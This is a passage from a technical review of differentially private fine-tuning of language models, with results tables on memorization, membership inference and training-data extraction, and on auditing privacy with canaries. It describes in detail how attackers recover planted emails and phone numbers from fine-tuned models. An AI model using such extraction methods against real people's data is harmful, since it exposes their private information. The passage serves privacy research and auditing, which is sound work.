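All four training runs use about the same amount of compute because they process the same number of examples. With the largest dataset, shared patterns are 3.5 times as clear and each example is less than half as visible.

The extra data has to come from new people. Hu and colleagues enlarged a set of invented author profiles by paraphrasing them, which repeated every author's secret. Memorization and the differences between runs both increased. When they instead doubled the set by adding new authors, the differences between runs were smaller than with either the original or the paraphrased set.

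### Which parameters are trained

Li, Tramèr and colleagues compared several ways of training GPT-2 on the restaurant task. RGP trains all the weights but adds noise to a compressed version of the gradient. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Method | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| RGP | 58.5 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| Prefix-tuning | 47.8 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
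| Full training from random weights | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |

The methods' scores differ by at most about four points without privacy and by up to 46 points with it. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the ranking. LoRA trained about 0.15 million parameters, prefix-tuning about 10 million and full fine-tuning about 125 million. Prefix-tuning also did badly in Du and colleagues' private runs. Training only the top two layers gave a score of 26.9 at ε = 8, barely better than starting from random weights.

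Yu and colleagues suggest that LoRA should do well because noise on the full set of weights pushes the model in every direction and can erase what it learned in pre-training, whereas LoRA confines the noise to a small set of possible changes. In their first experiments, private LoRA averaged 87.2% over four classification tasks with the smaller RoBERTa, while private full fine-tuning averaged 68.5%. With the other group's settings, the gap shrank to at most three points on average. LoRA's advantage may therefore be that it still works well with badly chosen settings.

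LoRA may also leak less because its starting matrices are random. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) argues that this randomness makes a common form of LoRA equivalent to training with noisy gradients. The protection holds only against an attacker who doesn't know the random matrices, and a published LoRA model may include them. This randomness is safer to treat as one explanation for low attack scores than as a substitute for added noise.

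### The 2021 recipes and current practice

Two 2021 papers began this line of work on private fine-tuning, when most private language models either performed poorly or had epsilons too large to guarantee much privacy. Both papers started from public models and used long training with large batches. The table gives their accuracy with the larger RoBERTa. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and SST-2 contains film reviews.

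| Training | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Tramèr and colleagues, ε = 3 | 86.4% | 93.0% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Li, Tramèr and colleagues, ε = 8 | 87.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, LoRA, ε = 6.7 | 87.8% | 95.3% | 87.4% | 90.8% |
| No privacy | 90.2% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 94.7% |

Raising ε from 3 to 8 improves accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Changing how the task is posed can improve it more. The usual method adds a new output layer with random weights, which must be trained under noise. Li, Tramèr and colleagues instead had RoBERTa fill in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review, as it did in pre-training. For the smaller RoBERTa at ε = 3, this raised accuracy on SST-2 from 86.1% to 91.9%.

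On QNLI at ε = 8, the larger RoBERTa scored 91.1% with this recipe and 84.3% in *PrivLM-Bench*. Attack results on the weaker model are poor evidence of how much the stronger one leaks, even though both have the same epsilon.

GPT-2 also became usable. Li, Tramèr and colleagues measured these perplexities on held-out everyday conversations. DialoGPT is a GPT-2 model already trained on online discussions.

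| Model | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.6 | 23.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 20.7 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| DialoGPT medium | 17.6 | 16.8 | 14.3 |

The private DialoGPT model predicts the dialogue better at ε = 3 than the small GPT-2 does without privacy, so a better starting model can more than make up for the utility lost to noise. Yu and colleagues found that larger models also lose less utility. When describing table entries at ε = 6.8, GPT-2 medium lost 5.1 BLEU points to privacy and GPT-2 XL lost 4.3.

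Work from 2025 and 2026 applies most of this recipe to newer models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* reports that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) uses much smaller batches of 64 or 256 for full and LoRA fine-tuning at ε = 2 and 9. On three of its datasets, the runs at ε = 2 reuse settings tuned at ε = 9. Those settings may not suit the heavier noise at ε = 2, so tuning could explain part of the quality difference between the two levels.

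Google trained VaultGemma, a private version of its Gemma model, from scratch with batches of about 500,000 examples. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a memorization test that gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some samples, and VaultGemma reproduced none.

### The same guarantee with different memorization

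Hu and colleagues tested whether models with the same epsilon memorize the same amount. They fine-tuned the small and large versions of GPT-2 with LoRA on 33,508 Enron emails. They tried 23 combinations of batch size, steps and learning rate on the small model and 15 on the large one, each with several random seeds. They set σ for each combination to give the same epsilon. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the untuned model, so that no model would appear private just because it had learned nothing.

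The secrets were 13 strings from the emails, such as phone numbers and signatures. The score for each secret is its length divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model write it out. A higher score means stronger memorization. The table gives the standard deviation of the average score across settings and across seeds with the same settings.

| ε | GPT-2 small, settings | GPT-2 small, seeds | GPT-2 large, settings | GPT-2 large, seeds |
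|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The choice of settings matters about twice as much as chance for most of these models when ε is above 1. The differences grow with ε and model size. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b (7 billion parameters) on the invented author profiles and asked it for each author's genre. At ε = 8, some versions revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed few.

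In a regression of the memorization score for the small GPT-2 at ε = 4, the coefficients are 0.13 for the logarithm of the batch size, 0.37 for the logarithm of the number of steps and 0.51 for the logarithm of the learning rate. If these are natural logarithms, the score rises by about 0.09 when the batch size doubles, 0.26 when the steps double and 0.35 when the learning rate doubles. Developers usually make these changes to improve a private model, so tuning for quality tends to increase memorization.

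The ranking differs from what q√T/σ would predict, since that ratio ignores the learning rate. The ratio describes how clearly an example's trace shows in the weights, but the ranking probably depends on how far training moves the weights. A secret appears in the model's output only if they move far enough, and that distance depends mostly on the number and size of the steps.

Hu and colleagues suggest three rules for choosing between settings with the same epsilon:

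1. If one run has a smaller batch, fewer steps or a lower learning rate, and none of the three is larger, expect it to memorize less.
2. If two runs process the same number of examples at the same learning rate, prefer the one with larger batches and fewer steps.
3. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.

The model selection method applies these rules to all runs that meet a minimum quality, then takes the worst-performing run that remains. The selected models memorized less than those chosen by the usual practice of taking the best-performing run. The rules were also better than guessing at predicting which of two models would memorize less, including at epsilons other than those used to derive the rules.

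One limit of these results is that each secret appeared in 24 to 925 emails, while the privacy guarantee covers one email at a time. At ε = 4, the group privacy rule gives an epsilon of 96 for 24 emails, which allows almost any amount of memorization. Differences in how well models remember a repeated signature also don't show that the same settings would expose a text that appears once. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (Downey, Dai and colleagues, 2022) found no memorization of planted sentences that appeared eight times or fewer, even without differential privacy.

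Second, Hu and colleagues trained on shuffled batches but calculated epsilon as if they had used Poisson sampling. They argue that this is harmless because they treated all runs the same way. But the gap between the two kinds of sampling depends on σ, which varied between runs, so some runs may have had a weaker true guarantee than others.

They also tried to explain the differences with an audit, which estimates a lower limit on epsilon from how well an attacker can detect planted canaries. The estimate varied between settings but was almost uncorrelated with memorization of the secrets (rank correlation −0.13). It followed model quality instead. When the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.003, held-out loss worsened from 2.87 to 3.08 and the audit's estimate fell, while memorization of the secrets kept rising. A badly tuned model can therefore have lower quality and memorize more, and an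 audit can miss the extra memorization.

### Clipping, noise and underfitting

A private model can leak less than an ordinary one for three reasons. Clipping limits how much each example can change the model, noise hides part of the remaining influence, and the model may have learned less overall (underfitting). Only clipping and noise together give a privacy guarantee.

Clipping can account for much of the reduction in leakage. In Jagannatha and colleagues' run with clipping and almost no noise, the strongest attack on GPT-2 lost most of its advantage. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models and speech recognition also found less memorization with clipping alone.

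*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) shows a pattern that could come from any of the three. Models that write code memorized significantly fewer snippets at ε = 0.1 and 1 than without privacy, but the differences between private settings were not significant. At ε = 10, memorization had already fallen by about 100% for import statements and about 20% for control-flow statements. The comparison with ordinary training gave p = 0.031, the lowest value this kind of test can give with five or six models, depending on the version of the test. With so few models, the test could easily miss a real difference between epsilons.

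Underfitting reduces memorization too. Downey and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The penalty noticeably reduced memorization of planted sentences only when it was stronger than the value that gave the lowest held-out loss, which made the model worse.

### Comparing models at equal perplexity

Most sweeps compare a private model with a fully trained ordinary one, which differs from it in clipping, noise and how much it has learned. A fairer comparison matches the two on quality. For Jawad and colleagues' run at ε = 6.37, it would go like this:

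1. Note the private model's perplexity on held-out notes, which is 26.7.
2. Train GPT-2 on the same notes without clipping or noise, and stop when the held-out perplexity reaches 26.7.
3. Run the same attacks on both models, with the same members and non-members.
4. Repeat the second step with clipping but no noise.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers GPT-2's perplexity from 52.3 to 11.9, so it must pass the private run's 26.7, probably during the first epoch. If attacks on a checkpoint saved at that point also score about 0.51, the private run offers a formal guarantee but no measurable advantage over stopping early. If they score 0.60, private training protects members better at the same perplexity.

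Stopping early leaves some notes unread, and those members can't leak, which lowers the attack score. The hard-token attack scored 0.698 after one full epoch. If training stopped after a quarter of the notes and each note the model had read leaked about as much, the score would be about 0.55. A second control could avoid this by training for all three epochs at a learning rate low enough to end at 26.7. The GPT-2 and BERT sweeps at different epsilons don't seem to include either control.

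Some results compare private and ordinary models of nearly equal quality. On film reviews, the accuracy of Amit and colleagues' private LoRA at ε = 2 was less than one point below that of ordinary LoRA, so underfitting explains little of the drop in the attack's AUC, which was only about 0.05.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained a small character-level model from scratch on news text with one canary inserted. Seven private models, trained with different epsilons, did not memorize the canary, and all had a lower test loss than a non-private model trained with plain SGD. That non-private model gave the canary an exposure of 9.5, which puts the canary in about the top 1 in 700 possible canaries. Underfitting can't explain why the private models memorized less, since they predicted new text better. However, they also used a different optimizer, so privacy was not the only difference. The best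 private model had a 10% higher test loss than the best non-private model.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues inserted canaries made of random words into the restaurant data, with ten copies of each. GPT-2 reached an exposure of 17.2 without differential privacy, which is about the maximum, but only 1.3 at ε = 3. GPT-2 can learn this task well at ε = 3, so underfitting is a less convincing explanation for the low exposure than it would be for a model that had barely improved. However, they did not test a non-private model of equal quality.

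In the strongest recent comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues plotted memorization against quality for several defences on models with up to 8 billion parameters, though not on GPT-2 or BERT. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss removed much of the memorization. It helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details such as names and phone numbers, because validation loss averages over all the text. Differential privacy removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

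The paper's own method, TRAP, trains a reference model on the other half of the data and penalises the main model whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference does. It brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality. This suggests that differential privacy sacrifices more quality than necessary to stop the memorization that the paper's tests measure. But TRAP gives no guarantee against other attacks, and private training struggles most on small datasets like the paper's.

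## Leakage that average attack scores miss

An attack with an AUC near 0.5 does no better than guessing on average, but the model can still leak private text. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, without privacy protection. The window-based attack had an AUC of only 0.514. Yet when they gave the model the words that came before a planted email address or phone number, it completed 62% of those that had appeared 50 times in the training data.

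Only 80 of the 800 planted details appeared that often. Even if the attack had identified all 80 and guessed at random on the others, its AUC would have been just 0.55.

### When only a few texts leak

If an attack ranks a share f of the members above every non-member and can only guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.5 + f/2. Suppose a model fine-tuned on 15,000 notes exposes 75 of them, or 0.5%. The AUC is then 0.5025, which cannot be distinguished from guessing because the standard error with 15,000 non-members is about 0.003. The leak is obvious at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the attack flags 15 non-members but about 90 members.

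A small enough epsilon rules out this situation. In Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 run at ε = 0.22, the guarantee limits the TPR at 0.1% FPR to about 0.13%, or 19 notes. For the run at ε = 6.37, the argument behind its strict AUC ceiling gives a much higher limit of about 2.5%, or 370 notes. The attacks on that run had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, but this doesn't show that every patient was safe.

### Better-informed attackers

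A near-chance score can also mean that the attack was weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much the number of reference models affects an attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, without differential privacy, and ran the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) that Carlini and colleagues introduced. LiRA trains many reference models, about half of them on any given text, and checks whether the target model's loss on that text looks more like the losses of the models trained on it or those of the other models.

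The attack reached an AUC of 0.683 with 128 reference models on a 140-million-parameter model, slightly larger than the smallest GPT-2. The AUC rose by 13.3% from one reference model to eight, and by another 7.6% from eight to 64. An attacker with one reference model, the number used in most attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2, would therefore have reached an AUC of at most about 0.56 on the same target.

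Adding reference models eventually stops helping the attack. Doubling them from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, and no model that trained for one epoch on the amount of text suited to its size reached an AUC of 0.7. Repeated training mattered more. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes, but these were pre-training runs without noise, so the scores don't carry over to private fine-tuning. Where noise sets a ceiling on AUC, adding reference models can't push the attack above it.

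In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested private fine-tuning, mainly on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and publicly documented training data. Their strongest attack, RMIA, compares a text's loss under the target model with its loss under a reference model, then compares the result with the results for other texts. In one version, the reference is a shadow model trained the same way on a different part of the private dataset. In another, it is the public Pythia-1B. The Min-K% attack uses no reference model and averages the log probabilities of a text's least likely tokens.

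The table gives AUCs averaged over four fine-tuning methods. The unfamiliar data are chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. The familiar data are books, code and emails from the collection that Pythia trained on.

| Attack | Unfamiliar data, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar data, ε = 0.1 | Familiar data, ε = 8 | Familiar data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, shadow model | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
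| RMIA, public model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves private data at real risk, and that developers need an epsilon below about 0.1. But leakage can't fully explain the attack scores at ε = 0.1, because no attack can have an AUC above 0.525 at that epsilon, or about 0.55 if the comparison replaces a text instead of removing it. Attacks on models fully fine-tuned on familiar data scored 0.75 at ε = 0.1 and 0.80 at ε = 8, so most of the score doesn't depend on the noise. The canary results raise the same doubt. In the same setting, random-token canaries had an average exposure of 3.74 at ε = 0.1 and 1.56 at ε = 8, when a canary that the model hasn't memorised should score about 1.44.

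Several things could inflate the scores. Marek and colleagues tried many attack settings and reported the best AUC. They also joined all the texts in a dataset and cut them into chunks of 256 tokens, which means many members may come from the same book. If the shadow model trained on the texts that served as non-members, the attack would partly detect what the shadow model had seen.

The LoRA results on familiar data are easier to believe. With a shadow model, the attack's AUC was 0.52 at ε = 0.1, which the guarantee allows, and 0.71 at ε = 8. With the public model as the reference, the AUC was 0.51 at ε = 0.1 and 0.52 at ε = 8. Overlap between the shadow model's data and the non-members could inflate the 0.71 too. Still, this is the benchmark's best evidence that an attack can score near chance at ε = 8 because the attacker lacks a shadow model.

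### Measuring epsilon with canaries

Privacy auditing turns an attack's success into a lower limit on epsilon. The auditor creates canaries, puts a random half of them into the training data, and attacks all of them. Rearranging the two inequalities that limit an attack's true and false positive rates gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

The auditor reports the larger of the two formulas' results. Suppose an attack flags 40 of 500 inserted canaries and 5 of 500 held-out canaries. The TPR is 8% and the FPR is 1%, so the first formula gives ln 8, or 2.08, and the second gives 0.07.

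However, five false alarms are too few to estimate the 1% FPR reliably. At 95% joint confidence, the TPR could be as low as 5.8% and the FPR as high as 2.3%. The first formula then gives a measured epsilon of about 0.9. A developer who claimed ε = 0.5 has made a mistake somewhere, while a claim of ε = 4 is consistent with the audit. If the attack guessed at random on the canaries it didn't flag, its AUC would be about 0.535.

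These confidence intervals assume that the tests are independent. Strict independence requires a separately trained model for each test, because canaries in the same run affect the same model. A 2023 method by Steinke and colleagues needs only one training run. The auditor decides at random which canaries to insert, and the attacker guesses the membership of only some of them, such as 100 out of 1,000.

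If δ is negligible, each membership guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. An attacker with 73% accuracy would get 84 or more of 100 guesses right less than 1% of the time, so 84 correct guesses support a measured ε of about 1 at 99% confidence. Even 100 correct guesses would support only 2.99, so a test with 100 guesses can't confirm a larger ε however much the model leaks.

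### GPT-2 audited at a stated epsilon of 4

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GPT-2. The attacker saw only the finished model's token probabilities and used the simple loss attack. The main innovation was the design of the canaries, each of which is a string of random tokens followed by a secret token. The secret is usually a random token from the vocabulary, but here it was a token added to the vocabulary for the audit, so the model had never seen it anywhere else.

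Results in the table are for the smallest GPT-2 unless another size is listed. The stated epsilon was 4 in every run. One dataset is for writing sentences from restaurant data, and PersonaChat contains conversations in which people describe themselves.

| Fine-tuning | Measured ε, new-token canaries, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence | Measured ε, random-token canaries, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
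| LoRA, restaurants | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Full, restaurants | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Full, PersonaChat | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| LoRA, PersonaChat | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Full, PersonaChat, GPT-2 large | 1.28 | 1.08 | – |
| Full, PersonaChat, GPT-2 XL | 1.29 | 1.00 | – |

At 99% confidence, random-token canaries gave a measured epsilon of exactly 0 in all four settings, so an auditor who used only those canaries would have found no leakage. The choice of canary also matters without differential privacy. When ordinary text preceded the secret token, the loss attack caught 42.4% of new-token canaries in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.4% of random-token ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

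No design for the secrets is always best. On PersonaChat with full fine-tuning, secrets made of two tokens that rarely follow each other gave 1.29, compared with 0.84 for new tokens.

The measured epsilon also depends heavily on how training treats the canaries. In the main runs, each canary had a 0.1 chance of joining the batch at each of 1,000 steps, so the model saw it about 100 times. When Panda and colleagues cut the run to 10 steps, so that the model saw each canary about once, and adjusted the noise to keep the stated epsilon at 4, the measured epsilon fell to 0. It also fell to 0 when the model trained on every token of the canary instead of only the secret one, and to 0.05 under LoRA with the word-embedding layer frozen.

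An audit of Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 runs would probably detect no leakage, because each note appears in a batch only about three times and the model trains on every token.

The gap between a stated epsilon of 4 and a measured epsilon of about 1 has several possible causes. The stated epsilon covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, but this attacker saw only the final outputs. The confidence interval lowers the measured epsilon, and a better attack might raise it. Weak learning also contributes, because models with lower perplexity tended to have higher measured epsilons. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 13.1 and a measured epsilon of 1.29, while the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.3 and a measured epsilon of 0.84.

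*The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) tries to predict these lower figures with a heuristic for how much the finished model reveals. It audited Gemma 2, privately fine-tuned on PersonaChat, using tokens that never occur in that dataset as canaries, and the heuristic predicted the measured epsilons well. Such an estimate may be closer to what attackers can do, but it isn't a guarantee. An audit can prove that a stated epsilon is too low, but not that the true epsilon is as low as the measured one.

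### Text that appears more than once

If the same phone number appears in k training examples, the privacy guarantee for that number must cover all k examples together. The group rule for a patient's related texts applies here too, multiplying ε by k and δ by k × e^((k − 1)ε).

The table applies the rule to ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. The last column uses the Gaussian curve for one release with μ = 1.12, multiplying μ by k.

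| Copies | ε | δ | AUC limit, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 50 | Above 1 | 1.00 |

At ten copies the guarantee says nothing. The Gaussian curve is more precise, and it also permits a nearly perfect attack.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA for three epochs on 75,000 examples of news classification, sentence-pair reasoning and finding personal details in text. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to this data, each in its original context and repeated 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, and kept another 1,000 details out of training for comparison. They trained each model three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with full differential privacy at ε = 5. The attacker gave the model the words before a detail and succeeded if the model wrote out the detail.

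The table shows the share of details extracted at 50 copies, the window-based attack's AUC over all copy levels, and accuracy on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, where random guessing scores about 33%. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Extracted, normal | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, private | AUC, normal | AUC, private | MNLI, normal | MNLI, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
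| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.631 | 0.453 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.738 | 0.497 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 0.514 | 0.492 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 0.697 | 0.470 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Without noise, extraction depended strongly on the number of copies. At one copy, it was below 1% for every model. At ten copies, it was 88% for Gemma-2-2B, 64% for Llama, 1% for Gemma-3-1B and zero for VaultGemma. Because each copy count used different details, Noor and colleagues also tested the same 50 details at several copy counts in Gemma-2-2B. The extraction rate rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

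VaultGemma's private pre-training did not protect details that it met later, during fine-tuning.

With ten copies, clipping alone cut the extraction rate from 64% to 2% for Llama and from 88% to 41% for Gemma-2-2B, but by 50 copies both models wrote out every detail. Gemma-3-1B leaked more with clipping than without it.

Private training at ε = 5 stopped every extraction attempt, including those that sampled ten different completions for each detail. At 50 copies, none of the 960 attempts using the model's most likely completion succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%.

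Noor and colleagues also ran a wider test at ε = 3, 5 and 8, with settings tuned separately for each model. The AUC stayed between 0.489 and 0.504, and nothing leaked at 1, 10 or 50 copies.

Private training reduced accuracy. In the main experiment, MNLI accuracy fell by 13 to 31 percentage points, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. The tuned settings helped Gemma-2-2B, which fell from 87.2% to 79.2% at ε = 5, but Llama still fell from 79.5% to 47.2%. Raising epsilon from 3 to 8 recovered only 0.7 to 2.1 points. Ordinary clipping barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it.

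### Why private training stopped the extraction

The group rule gives no useful guarantee at 50 copies, so the formal guarantee doesn't explain these zeros. The final weights may still contain a clear trace of the repeated details. By the rough method used for the GPT-2 runs, these settings imply a σ of about 0.46, and one copy shifts the weights along its own gradient by at most 0.1 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. Fifty copies pushing in the same direction would shift them by up to 5 standard deviations. An attacker who knew that gradient, and where training would have ended without the detail, could detect a shift that large almost every time.

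A model must memorize a phone number much more strongly to write it out than to leave a detectable trace of it. At each step, it has to give the correct next token a higher probability than any other. The learning rate was low, at 0.00001, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that low learning rates reduce this kind of memorization at any given epsilon.

Clipping alone didn't prevent extraction, so the protection came from the noise. The noise may have worked partly by causing underfitting, because the private models had learned less in general.

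In *PrivLM-Bench*, GPT-2 XL still exposed many repeated canaries at ε = 8. The test counted a canary as exposed if the model gave it a higher probability than similar canaries, which is a weaker requirement than generating the text.

Membership scores are also weak predictors of which training details a model will write out, so an audit for extraction has to include extraction attempts. Noor and colleagues checked whether each score was higher for the training-data details that the model later wrote out. Across the runs without noise, loss predicted extraction with an AUC of 0.691 and the window-based score with an AUC of 0.544, where 0.5 is guessing. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction in their pre-trained models.

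### One example or one person

A privacy guarantee protects whatever the developer counts as one example. Marek and colleagues count each 256-token chunk as an example, so a document of 2,560 tokens spans about ten examples. At ε = 8, the group privacy rule gives the whole document an epsilon of 80, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

A person may write hundreds of emails, and a patient with a chronic illness may have dozens of notes. Attackers can pool one person's texts, as Jagannatha and colleagues did for patients. Panda and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who tests a collection of one user's texts poses a stronger threat than one who tests a single text.

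A hospital can prevent this by treating all of a patient's notes as one example, but its dataset then shrinks. Suppose the 15,000 notes in Jawad and colleagues' run at ε = 6.37 came from 3,000 patients with five notes each. With four patients per batch and three epochs, σ only has to rise from 0.40 to roughly 0.44 to keep ε at about 6. But training then takes a fifth as many steps, so less of the noise cancels, and the signal-to-noise ratio for a pattern that all patients share falls to about 40% of its former value. The real loss is probably smaller, because averaging five notes cancels some of their differences, so the shared pattern makes up more of each clipped gradient.

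Capping the number of notes per patient is a compromise that sacrifices less. In that run, the approximate upper limit on AUC for detecting a patient is 0.83 with at most two notes each, compared with 0.99 with all five.

Even person-level accounting covers only the texts the developer has linked to that person. A patient's diagnosis may also appear in a relative's notes or in emails between doctors, and these would stay in the data if the patient's own notes were removed. None of these guarantees covers what people type into the model after training. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reconstructed 94% of test prompts exactly from GPT-2's internal states.

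### Are worst-case attackers realistic?

A developer could reply that few real attackers resemble the ones in these tests. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other training example and watches every training step. Panda and colleagues' best canaries contain tokens that appear nowhere else, and the model sees each canary about 100 times. The shadow-model attack needs another sample of the same private dataset. Attackers without these advantages had average AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.55 at ε = 8 in Marek and colleagues' benchmark. Lowy and colleagues' analysis also supports this view, since an attacker who is unsure about the rest of the data learns much less.

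This argument is good for typical texts but weaker for unusual ones, and the people behind unusual texts may have the most to lose. A rare drug name, a foreign surname or an account number is closer to Panda and colleagues' canaries than to the average clinical note. When they replaced the random tokens in their canaries with ordinary text from the test set, the measured epsilon was still 0.63 at 95% confidence, though only 0.28 at 99%. Text can also be repeated without an adversary, because email signatures and phone numbers recur naturally.

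The attacker's disadvantages may also be temporary. Someone who works at another hospital has similar notes. Training 128 reference models takes a lot of compute for a large language model, but an individual could do it for the smallest GPT-2, which takes little compute to fine-tune. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers can keep trying better methods on them for years.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which canaries that look nothing like the private data give estimates closer to the worst case, while canaries that resemble it may do more to reassure users that texts like theirs are safe. Auditors can also insert repeated canaries to test how well training protects a secret that a small group shares, without repeating anyone's real data. A hospital that wants to measure leakage for both its ordinary and its unusual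 patients would need to use canaries that resemble its records and canaries that don't, and report the two results separately instead of averaging them.
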